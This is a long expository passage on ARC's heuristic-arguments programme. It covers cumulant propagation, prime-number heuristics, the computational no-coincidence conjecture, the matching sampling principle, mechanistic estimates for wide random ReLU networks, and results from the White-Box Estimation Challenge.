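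This creates a problem of definition, because a program that tests random inputs counts as a heuristic estimator. Requiring estimators to be deterministic wouldn't exclude such a program, since it could use a fixed formula to choose inputs that look random. Christiano and colleagues say they want "deductive" estimators, which work forwards from the definition of the circuit, but admit they can't define the difference.

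### Cumulant propagation

Their best attempt at an estimator works on circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator goes through the circuit one gate at a time and can track more or less detail.

The crudest version tracks only means, adding them at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), this gives 0 × 1 = 0, but the true mean is 1 because z₂ appears in both factors.

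A better version also tracks covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. The mean E[XY] is exactly E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). The two factors in the example have covariance 1, so this version gets the right answer. But if a later gate combines XY with another quantity Z, we then need the covariance of XY with Z. That depends on how X, Y and Z all vary together, which we can't work out from the pairwise covariances.

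Cumulants provide a default. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three variables, it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X],

which is whatever remains of the mean of XYZ after we account for the individual means and the pairs. If we have no information about the three together, we set this remainder to zero. The same pattern extends to four or more variables. The presumption of independence is the case of two variables, where we set the covariance to zero.

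The primes show why the remainder can matter. For a random n, let X, Y and Z be 1 when n, n + 2 and n + 4 respectively are prime, and 0 otherwise, and let p be the chance that each is prime. The Hardy–Littlewood formula gives a chance of about 1.32p² that any two of them are both prime, so each covariance is about 0.32p². Setting the third cumulant to zero then gives an estimate of p³ + 3 × 0.32p³, or 1.96p³, for the chance that all three are prime. The true chance is practically zero, because 3 always divides one of the three numbers. Assuming independence gives an estimate of p³, so accounting for every pair almost doubles the error.

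In cumulant propagation, an argument is a list of cumulants worth tracking. The estimator computes those and sets the rest to zero. Adding an argument makes the list longer. This is a modest example of a formal language for heuristic arguments, and Christiano and colleagues report that it has five of the six properties, all except respect for proofs.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. We have tracked Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z), which are both 0.9, but not Cov(X, Z), which the estimator therefore sets to zero. The mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

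1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

A square can't be negative, so its average can't be either. The problem is that the missing covariance could not have been zero. X and Z are both so strongly correlated with Y that their covariance with each other must be at least 0.62.

Replacing −1.2 with 0 would break linearity, since the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. It would also discard what we had learned from the covariances. It is better to assume that X and Z are related only through Y. Their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the mean of the square is 0.42.

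This repair doesn't carry over to higher cumulants. Take a single variable X with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100, and set its other cumulants to zero. The mean of (100X − X³)² would then be 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085, which is impossible for a square. (The paper gives −8,485, because it uses 100 for the mean of X⁴ instead of 103.) The repair for pairs is based on choosing the most random distribution that fits the known facts, and here no distribution fits them. Even when one does, Christiano and colleagues know no way to find the most random one for higher cumulants without an exponential amount of work.

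### Errors that an estimator could predict

Work published in 2024 made progress on individual properties but did not find an estimator that has them all. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) treats the problem as part of the wider question of how to form sensible beliefs when we can't take in all the relevant information. For example, a patient might have the results of five tests for a disease without knowing whether the tests tend to go wrong together. For circuits, Neyman studies estimates based on linear regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data, and then considers the requirements of linearity and respect for proofs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note that linear programming, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, can meet both requirements, but with many drawbacks.

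Linearity and respect for proofs still leave a lot undecided. If we estimate the earlier quantities A and B, which are each either 0 or 1, at 1/2 each, these two properties allow any estimate of AB from 0 to 1/2. Only the presumption of independence singles out 1/4, and nobody can yet state that property in general.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore look for further conditions that would narrow the choice. Their starting point is that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If we expect that tomorrow's evidence will raise our estimate, we should raise it today. In symbols, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

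G(G(Y; Π); Π′) = G(Y; Π′).

Under iterated estimation, named after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, the best guess at a later estimate is the present estimate. In the example of the square roots, the estimate before any proofs is 90, so the best guess at the estimate after the first proof should also be 90.

The twin prime calculation shows how an estimator could break this rule. We double the naive figure to allow for evenness, and every later correction for divisibility then lowers it. This is predictable from the general formula for those corrections, so an estimator that had the formula but stayed at the doubled figure would have a predictable error.

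A related condition, error orthogonality, says that the error in one estimate shouldn't be predictable from any other estimate. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then

G((Y − G(Y; Π)) × G(X; Π₁); Π₂) = 0.

If this failed, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X.

Both conditions are hard to use because they concern an estimator's estimates of its own output. A designer could satisfy iterated estimation by treating such estimates as a special case, so satisfying it would not be evidence that the estimator's other estimates are good. Any serious estimator will also be a complicated program, so it is hard to work out what it should estimate about itself.

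Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also try a more objective test, which they call accuracy. They choose a probability distribution over quantities Y and require the estimator's errors, Y − G(Y), to average zero over it. More generally, the errors must be uncorrelated with a chosen predictor X, so that the average of (Y − G(Y)) × X is zero.

Even this is hard to achieve. One of their test problems is estimating the mean of a product of normal variables when all the covariances are known. They prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even for a small and simple set of predictors, which means it is at least as hard as counting exactly how many inputs make a logic circuit return 1. No efficient method is known for that. They conjecture that no accurate estimator for this problem, linear or not, can be computed efficiently. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions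 about the predictors, and they leave the general case open.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

All of this assumes that there are arguments to be found. Suppose we discovered that there are only finitely many twin primes. The Hardy–Littlewood argument gives this a probability of zero, so we would naturally look for a relation that number theorists had missed, but there might not be one.

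Christiano and colleagues call an estimator sound if, whatever arguments have driven its estimated probability for a true statement towards zero, further arguments can bring it back up to some fixed positive level. They summarise the claim that a good sound estimator exists as "everything happens for a reason". The claim specifies a good estimator because there are trivial ways to be sound, such as never giving a probability of zero, always following the longest argument, or keeping a little probability in reserve for reasons nobody has thought of.

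In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) reaches a similar idea from mathematical practice. Most mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π in the long run, although nobody can even rule out that every digit beyond some point is 0 or 1. Gowers gives two grounds for this belief. First, a bias would need a reason, and nearly all the reasons one can imagine would produce a bias visible in the first million digits. Second, tests on far more digits have found no bias. He calls the first ground the no-coincidence principle, which says that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

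This leads him to an unusual account of what it means to call an unproved statement "probably true". The statement is either true or false, but for it to be false, something like a miracle would have to happen, and that would need a reason. When we call the statement probably true, we are judging that such reasons are rare. This kind of judgement can be sensible but wrong. A person who doesn't know the number theory would confidently deny that e^(π√163) is within a million millionth of a whole number. But it equals 640,320³ + 744 apart from some extremely small terms, and there is a good reason why.

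The account also explains why checking cases supports some conjectures and not others. Consider the claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. Every check of Goldbach's conjecture so far fits this claim equally well, yet nobody believes it. Goldbach's conjecture would be false only if an unlikely coincidence in the distribution of the primes left some even number without such a sum, whereas the usual distribution would be enough to make the modified claim false.

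In the same paper, Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90 percent chance of being true. He was not more confident partly because the zeta function settles into its typical behaviour very slowly. If the hypothesis is false for some strange reason, the evidence might appear only far beyond the zeros anyone had computed.

Gowers doesn't claim to have a full definition of a miracle, but roughly, it is an event that was very unlikely beforehand and has a very simple description. A run of six 9s starts at the 762nd decimal place of π, which he finds surprising but not surprising enough to need a reason. A rough calculation supports him. There are 7,620 ways to choose a digit and a starting place up to the 762nd, and each has a one in a million chance of giving such a run, so the chance of seeing at least one is a little under 1 percent.

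ARC would like to replace mathematicians' taste with this kind of calculation. Jacob Hilton, one of its researchers, explains in an online comment that ARC hopes to use the complexity of a statement. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance, and those ten need no explanation. The principle applies only when such coincidences happen much more often than that.

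### A version that could be false

In early 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have no such cases because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

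The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept. ("Reasonably short" means at most a fixed power of the size of the circuit.)
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as a heuristic argument. It doesn't have to be a proof, and the program will sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. We would then expect only one counterexample on average, so the chance of none rises to about 1/e, or 37 percent. Once the advice describes this structure, the property is no longer surprising, and the program has to accept all such circuits even though most of them lack the property.

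ARC abandoned simpler versions, including one about circuits that return a single bit and always return 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit do that anyway, and a checking program could succeed by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. Sampling doesn't work so easily in the final version, because counterexamples can be far too rare to find by chance.

If we changed 99 percent to 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that whenever a circuit never returns 1, there is a short proof that it never does. The Alignment Research Center regards its conjecture as much weaker. It also expects that nobody could prove the conjecture from the usual axioms of mathematics, since a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

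The evidence for the general principle is mostly historical. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found a heuristic explanation, if not a proof, for a significant majority of well-studied regularities, and that an unexplained one would be famous. The examples from number theory fit this view, since the missing squares in circle packings and the bias in last digits both turned out to have explanations. But nobody has counted the cases, and an explanation can take many decades to find, as it did for Chebyshev's bias. If a regularity can go unexplained for that long without counting as evidence against the principle, it is hard to see what historical evidence could.

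Christiano and colleagues themselves offer one possible counterexample. The standard axioms of set theory allow infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. Most mathematicians believe that none does. The way the axioms build up sets may explain why, but Christiano and colleagues don't think anyone can judge this without a working estimator.

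Others doubt that the principle holds for circuits in general. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects it to hold for many systems that are easy to compress, but for "dumb reasons", and to fail elsewhere. The success of heuristics about primes doesn't answer this objection, because the primes have a very short definition, while the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, including those with no known short description.

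Gowers's principle concerns natural statements, and his reasons are ones that a mathematician could recognise. The Alignment Research Center instead needs reasons that a program can check, whether or not a person could understand them, because it wants to explain how trained neural networks achieve results that would be astonishing if they happened by chance. It says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose confidence that such explanations exist and change its research direction.

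The conjecture remains open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that it would imply a stronger version of itself under a plausible extra assumption. ARC has turned to a more limited goal, the matching sampling principle, under which estimates based on a network's structure need only be at least as good as estimates from random sampling. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes the change as a move to theoretical work on simple networks with random weights. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the new principle has led to many concrete technical problems over about 15 months, and work on them has clarified the larger aim.

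## How is independence assumed and corrected when estimating what a neural network does?

A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The task is to use the weights to estimate the network's average output over random inputs, or the chance of some rare output.

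The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to calculate the answer from the weights instead, and calls the result a mechanistic estimate. The main difficulty is the same as with twin primes. All the units in a layer depend on the same inputs, so assuming they are independent gives a wrong answer that we then have to correct.

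### One layer by hand

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If a unit's total has the standard normal distribution, its output has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The output's mean square is 1/2, since positive totals account for half the mean square of a standard normal. The variance is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34.

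Now add the outputs of two such units. The mean of the sum is 0.80 however the units are related, but the variance depends on the relation:

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

If the units are independent, the covariance is 0 and the sum has a variance of 0.68. If they are copies of each other, the covariance is 0.34 and the variance is 1.36. The covariance corrects the independence estimate, much as the factor of 1.32 does for twin primes.

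Most pairs of units lie between these extremes. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal inputs. Suppose one unit's total is z₁ and the other's is 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. Both totals are standard normal, and their covariance is ρ = 0.6. The covariance of the two outputs is then

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …,

which comes to about 0.18. The variance of the sum is therefore 1.04.

Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU to the difference. The difference has a mean of 0. If it were normally distributed, the unit's average output would be 0.40 times the standard deviation of the difference.

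| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| The two variances, as if the units were independent | 0.329 |
| Their covariance as well | 0.227 |
| The fourth cumulant of the difference as well | 0.206 |
| True value | 0.178 |

Including the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. Much of the remaining error arises because the difference is far from normal. Both units output 0 about 35 percent of the time, which makes the difference exactly 0. Including the third cumulant doesn't change the estimate, since it is 0 by symmetry, and including the fourth reduces the error only a little.

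Wide networks are easier to estimate because their higher-order corrections are smaller. A unit's total is much closer to normally distributed when it adds up hundreds of small terms than when it adds up two.

### Carrying the corrections through more layers

Cumulant propagation, the method that Christiano and colleagues introduced for circuits, repeats this calculation layer by layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, adapt it to feed-forward networks with random weights. ("MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, another name for such a network.)

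The inputs are independent standard normals, so the presumption of independence is true at the start. Each layer then takes weighted sums and applies ReLU. The weighted sums require no approximation, because the covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of their terms, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule. For ReLU, the method uses an approximation, a series like the one above cut off after a few terms. As with circuits, it sets most cumulants above some order K to zero.

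Keeping only the first two terms of the series works well for the covariance between two different units but badly for a unit's own variance. In a random network 256 units wide, the covariance between two different units' totals is typically around 1/16 of their variance, so ρ is around 1/16 and leaving out the ρ⁴ term changes the answer by about six parts in a million. For a unit's own variance, ρ is 1, and the first two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341, a 3 percent error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

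Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such single-unit quantities separately. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order. In a test without these two adjustments, the squared error stopped falling as the networks became wider.

Each further order costs more. If every layer has n units, one run of the network takes an effort of about n² per layer, and averaging N runs gives a squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The table compares this with cumulant propagation at a fixed depth:

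| Highest order tracked | What this order adds | Squared error shrinks like | Effort grows like | Squared error of sampling for that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means, and the total variance | 1/n | n² | Does not shrink |
| 2 | Covariances of pairs | 1/n² | n³ | 1/n |
| 3 | Cumulants of triples | 1/n³ | n³ | 1/n |
| 4 | Cumulants of groups of four | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | 1/n² |

A full list of third cumulants has n³ entries, or nearly 17 million for n = 256, and pushing it through a layer directly would take about n⁴ operations. Wu and colleagues save a factor of n by storing the list as a combination of smaller tables. In practice, the third order still takes much more computation than the second, and the amount grows with the square of the depth rather than linearly.

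They prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor of about n. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU. Each estimate is for one particular network with known weights, but the theorem covers only the average error over random choices of weights, so the estimate could be badly wrong for a few unusual networks.

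The method is weakest on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers between the input and the output. Even if that is right, a higher order K need not reduce the error, because the constant also depends on K. In their tests, a higher order sometimes made the estimate worse for narrow networks.

### The matching sampling principle

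ARC adopted sampling as its standard of comparison in 2025. Before then, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it had no benchmark for deciding whether a mechanistic estimate was good enough. Researchers can check by proof or experiment whether a method beats sampling, and the comparison is directly relevant to ARC's intended use, estimating how often an AI model would do something catastrophic.

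Sampling is very slow when such outputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and we know from the structure of the model that they are independent. The chance that all three hold is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one example, but a few million runs for each condition are enough to roughly estimate the three separate chances.

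The saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always held together, the three separate estimates would be the same, but the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than their product. The calculation for consecutive primes also overlooked a relation, but there it made the estimate too high.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, for any number N:

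- The estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for N runs of the network.
- Its squared error is no larger than the average squared error from N random samples.
- The advice is at most a constant multiple of the length of the list of weights.

Because the advice could simply state the answer, ARC gives the network an extra input, called the context, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The estimator must do well on average over contexts, and the advice is usually too short to list an answer for each one.

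ARC's argument for the principle resembles its argument that coincidences have reasons. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might return 1 for 49 percent of inputs when a simple calculation gives 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. The cause may be that different gates reuse the same inputs, which can be included in the advice. Or it may be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case, the advice should be that only those ten bits matter, and the estimator can check the combinations itself.

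If the estimator had time to check only 512 combinations, it would assume that the rest split evenly. Its squared error would be about a quarter of that from 512 random samples, so knowing the structure wouldn't help dramatically. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It expects a method that always matches sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

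Because advice is useful only if someone can find it, a second version of the principle says that a program can build up the advice during training, with about as much effort as the training itself. The Alignment Research Center thinks that watching the training is necessary. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the finished code except its output for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless.

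### What makes an estimate mechanistic?

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. It illustrates the rule with the problem of estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where each number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

Suppose we test 1,000 numbers and find 520 with the value +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start from the presumption that the two values are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. The surplus of 40 would then apply only to the tested numbers, so the estimated average over all 2³⁰ numbers would be 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

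If the values behave like fair coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size, so the second estimate is much better. If the values had a real bias, the mechanistic estimator would miss it until someone gave it a reason for the bias. ARC accepts this and claims only that such a reason would exist.

The rule allows an estimator to choose at random which parts of a calculation to examine, as long as it doesn't treat those parts as representative of the rest.

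### Products of random factors

ARC first matched sampling on problems that need no advice. One such problem is to estimate the share of all directions that lie within 90 degrees of every one of k randomly chosen vectors. Half of all directions lie within 90 degrees of any single vector, so assuming independence gives 1/2^k. But if two of the vectors are 60 degrees apart, the share within 90 degrees of both is 1/3 rather than 1/4.

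The answer is the average of a product of k factors, each of which is 1 if a direction is allowed and 0 if it isn't. ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step, it replaces the product with the closest polynomial of limited degree, then averages the final polynomial exactly. To compete with N samples in n dimensions, the degree limit must be the largest d for which n^d is at most N. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, d is 3. Discarding the higher-degree terms has the same purpose as setting high cumulants to zero.

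ARC found that this method is competitive with sampling, and extended it to other averages of random products. One extension estimates what share of true-or-false assignments satisfies a random logical formula. Another estimates the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The permanent is the sum of all products that take exactly one entry from each row and column. These problems all have random inputs. When ARC described the method, it had no solution for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

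Whether a network's outputs for different inputs are independent depends on the function that its units apply. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when that function is nonlinear and averages zero for a standard normal input.

ReLU fails the test because its average is 0.40. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length, the correlation between the totals they produce, over random choices of weights, is 0 in the first layer, 0.32 in the second, 0.49 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth. Subtracting a constant from ReLU to make its average zero removes the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson propose networks of this kind as a test case for ARC's conjecture about coincidences, since a striking pattern in their outputs would be harder to dismiss as ordinary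 correlation.

### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on ReLU networks with random weights. They compared its estimates with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples for networks built from five random seeds. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling.

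These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

The advantage is larger for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the total exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. The third-order method used about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The third-order method had a typical error of less than 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller, about two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to probabilities almost 10,000 times smaller than those sampling could handle.

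The method can do this without needing any samples of the rare event because it approximates the total's distribution and calculates how much of it lies above 3. This relies on the assumption that the tail of the distribution follows from the cumulants the method tracks, which is reasonable for a sum of many small random contributions.

In an earlier study, from 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried a related idea on small trained language models with up to four layers. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next piece of text, for probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One of their methods ran the model on n sampled inputs and split its final internal state for each input into two parts. It treated the two parts as independent, so it could combine every first part with every second part to get n² artificial states.

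For these trained models, presuming independence gave better estimates than plain sampling but worse ones than importance sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for having chosen them too often.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, ran a public competition to improve on these methods. Entrants had to estimate the average output of each unit in the final layer of a random ReLU network, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. When ARC announced the contest, it said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

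The results of Phase 1 didn't support this. The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant's survey of the published entries, compiled with a language model's help, explains that with cumulants, an error in a layer's estimated mean passes to the next layer at almost full size, so errors from all 32 layers accumulate. It also reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, and that the fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

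The successful samplers weren't simply treating the networks as black boxes. For example, one team used a quick calculation from the weights to sort units into those that almost always output 0, those that almost always pass their total on unchanged, and those in between. The team then used most of its samples on the last group. Other teams used a mechanistic estimate to reduce the random error of a sampler. (The entries at the very top of the leaderboard hadn't published their methods when the survey appeared.)

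For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error bound is right, the reduction matters more with each additional order.

One entrant, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published detailed measurements in September. The third-order method as Wu and colleagues describe it would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget, so 504aldo found cheaper ways to carry nearly the same information:

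| Method | Squared error, in units of 10⁻⁸ | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances only | 393 | 2.4% |
| Plain sampling | about 120 | 100% |
| Third cumulants as well | 4.5 | 50% |
| Third cumulants, part of the fourth and further savings | 2.1 | 25% |

The competition multiplies the error by the share of the budget used, and the last method beats sampling by a factor of about 200 on that measure. The method ranked only around tenth on the leaderboard at the time. Several of the leading entries were more accurate and used less of the budget, and 504aldo didn't know how they worked.

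Each layer of ReLUs makes the distribution of the totals less normal, and 504aldo found that every earlier layer's contribution still matters at the end. Leaving out even one contribution roughly quadrupled the error. Even with random weights, relations between units that arise early in a network can't safely be treated as noise later.

The last method in the table is only partly deductive. It estimates some of the fourth cumulants from the covariances, using a rule that 504aldo fitted to eight networks and could not explain. The rule worked on the competition's other networks, but we have to trust that it will work on new ones, and ARC's definition of a mechanistic estimate is meant to exclude this kind of trust.

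Both phases used random weights. The results support the view that cumulant propagation does well when networks are wide compared with their depth and poorly when they aren't. The change of shape between phases makes the later success less surprising, but a 200-fold advantage at 16 layers is still far more than one would expect from ARC's own tests at eight layers.

### What changes when a network is trained

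An estimator can safely drop high-order cumulants when a network's weights are random, because nothing makes a particular group of units act together. But training can make units act together. For example, a network could learn to give some output only when ten units are all active, and the means and covariances might barely reflect this. ARC expects that an estimator for trained networks will need advice about which higher cumulants to track, updated a little at each training step.

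Wu and colleagues saw a hint of the difficulty when they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce their estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates become less reliable as the smaller network's weights stop being random.

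ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights used a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and training sets only the weights out of it. Low-order cumulants needn't be the largest ones in this network, so ARC proposed to describe the network as a polynomial in its inputs and supply the coefficients as advice. In 2025 it reported that a program could probably learn these coefficients alongside training. The average output then depends on an infinite sum built from the coefficients. ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate sizes.

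Another idea is to separate structure from randomness. The advice would describe a more structured random process for which the trained weights are a typical outcome, and the estimator would treat the weights as a random draw from that process. Granville's model of the primes similarly combines a fixed sieve with a random draw. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse, and the useful structure might then be in the scrambled result.

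Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a collection of them, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as models that nobody has yet fully interpreted. ARC also says it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and turning it into advice.

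## How far does the record on primes carry over to neural networks?

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's returning head, divides its plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he thinks is less likely than not. If someone did explain a large language model, he expects we could predict its behaviour about as well as we estimate things in physics or number theory.

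The record on primes is better evidence about whether explanations exist than about how much work it takes to find them. ARC researchers and a critic have published some of the comparisons with neural networks, and the rest are inferences from the record.

| Point | Primes | Neural networks | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A one-line definition | A complete list of weights | *Returning to ARC* |
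| Proof | Out of reach for many questions | Out of reach for large networks | Christiano and colleagues |
| Corrections | One formula covers every prime | Each trained network needs its own | Inference |
| Source of correlations | Nobody chose them | Training selects them | Alignment Research Center |
| Time to find corrections | Centuries | Roughly as long as training | Inference |
| Who judges whether a model applies | Number theorists | A program | Inference |
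| Rare exceptions | Counts off by a few percent | Possibly a complete change of behaviour | Inference |
| Facts from outside | None | Training data, users and tools | A former ARC researcher |

### What the two have in common

Primes and neural networks are both fully specified, but the obstacles to proof differ. Checking cases could never settle whether there are infinitely many twin primes, whereas running a network with 100 input bits on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would settle any question about its average output. The obstacle for networks is the amount of computation required, and it is severe. Christiano and colleagues doubt that we have any reason to expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

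Assuming independence and then adding corrections has worked for twin primes and for wide random networks. But for twin primes, one formula gives the correction for every prime, and the corrections for large primes are tiny. A layer of 256 units contains 32,640 pairs, 2.8 million triples and about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, and nothing guarantees that the larger groups matter less once the weights are trained.

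The case for the analogy also relies on what happened when heuristics failed. The Alignment Research Center claims only that a more sophisticated argument explains each failure, not that heuristic arguments are always right. Evenness, quadratic reciprocity and the identity for cubes all fit this claim, though mathematicians may remember explained failures better than unexplained ones.

The same history is much weaker evidence that explanations can be found with a manageable amount of effort. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan reported the bias in last digits and derived it in the same paper, but Chebyshev noticed his bias in 1853, and nobody fully measured and explained it until 1994. These examples show no steady relation between how hard a pattern is to notice and how hard it is to explain.

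### Training selects for joint effects

In ARC's example of a mechanistic estimate, the default assumption is that numbers with an even count of prime factors are as common as numbers with an odd count, and that whether one number's count is even or odd is unrelated to whether another's is. This assumption works well for averages. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, among the numbers up to N, the difference between the two totals is at most about √N, multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N. The difference between heads and tails in N fair coin tosses would be about the same size.

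Nobody arranged the whole numbers to defeat that default, but training adjusts all of a network's weights together until the outputs score well. The Alignment Research Center itself draws this contrast, and adds that a model's weights may have come to look good in misleading ways.

Correlations chosen for their joint effect can be undetectable in small groups of units. If 24 units are independent and each is active half the time, all 24 are active together for about one input in 16.8 million. Suppose instead that the pattern of active units comes from the extended Golay code, a list of 4,096 patterns used for correcting errors in transmitted data, with each pattern equally likely. Any seven units are still exactly independent, so an estimator that tracked the joint cumulants of every group of up to seven units, more than half a million groups, would still give one in 16.8 million. But one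 of the 4,096 patterns has every unit active, so the true frequency is one in 4,096.

This structure has a short explanation: twelve of the units determine the other twelve by simple rules about odd and even totals. Given those rules as advice, an estimator would get the right answer at once. Without them, it would have to check groups of eight units, and only 759 of the 735,471 such groups show anything unusual. Ordinary training may never produce a code like this. The example shows only that checking all the small groups can't rule out a large joint effect.

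Selection can also make an estimate inaccurate without creating any structure. Suppose a training program tries random settings of the weights and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from the estimate. With a million settings, the chosen one will typically be about five standard deviations away. With 2ᵏ settings, the distance is about √(2k log 2) standard deviations, which is 37 for k = 1,000. The squared error is then about 1.4k times its usual size, so an estimator that doesn't account for the selection needs roughly k times as much work to compensate. For this reason, ARC considers a version of its principle that allows extra time in proportion to the number of parameters, but doesn't expect that much extra time to be practical for anyone.

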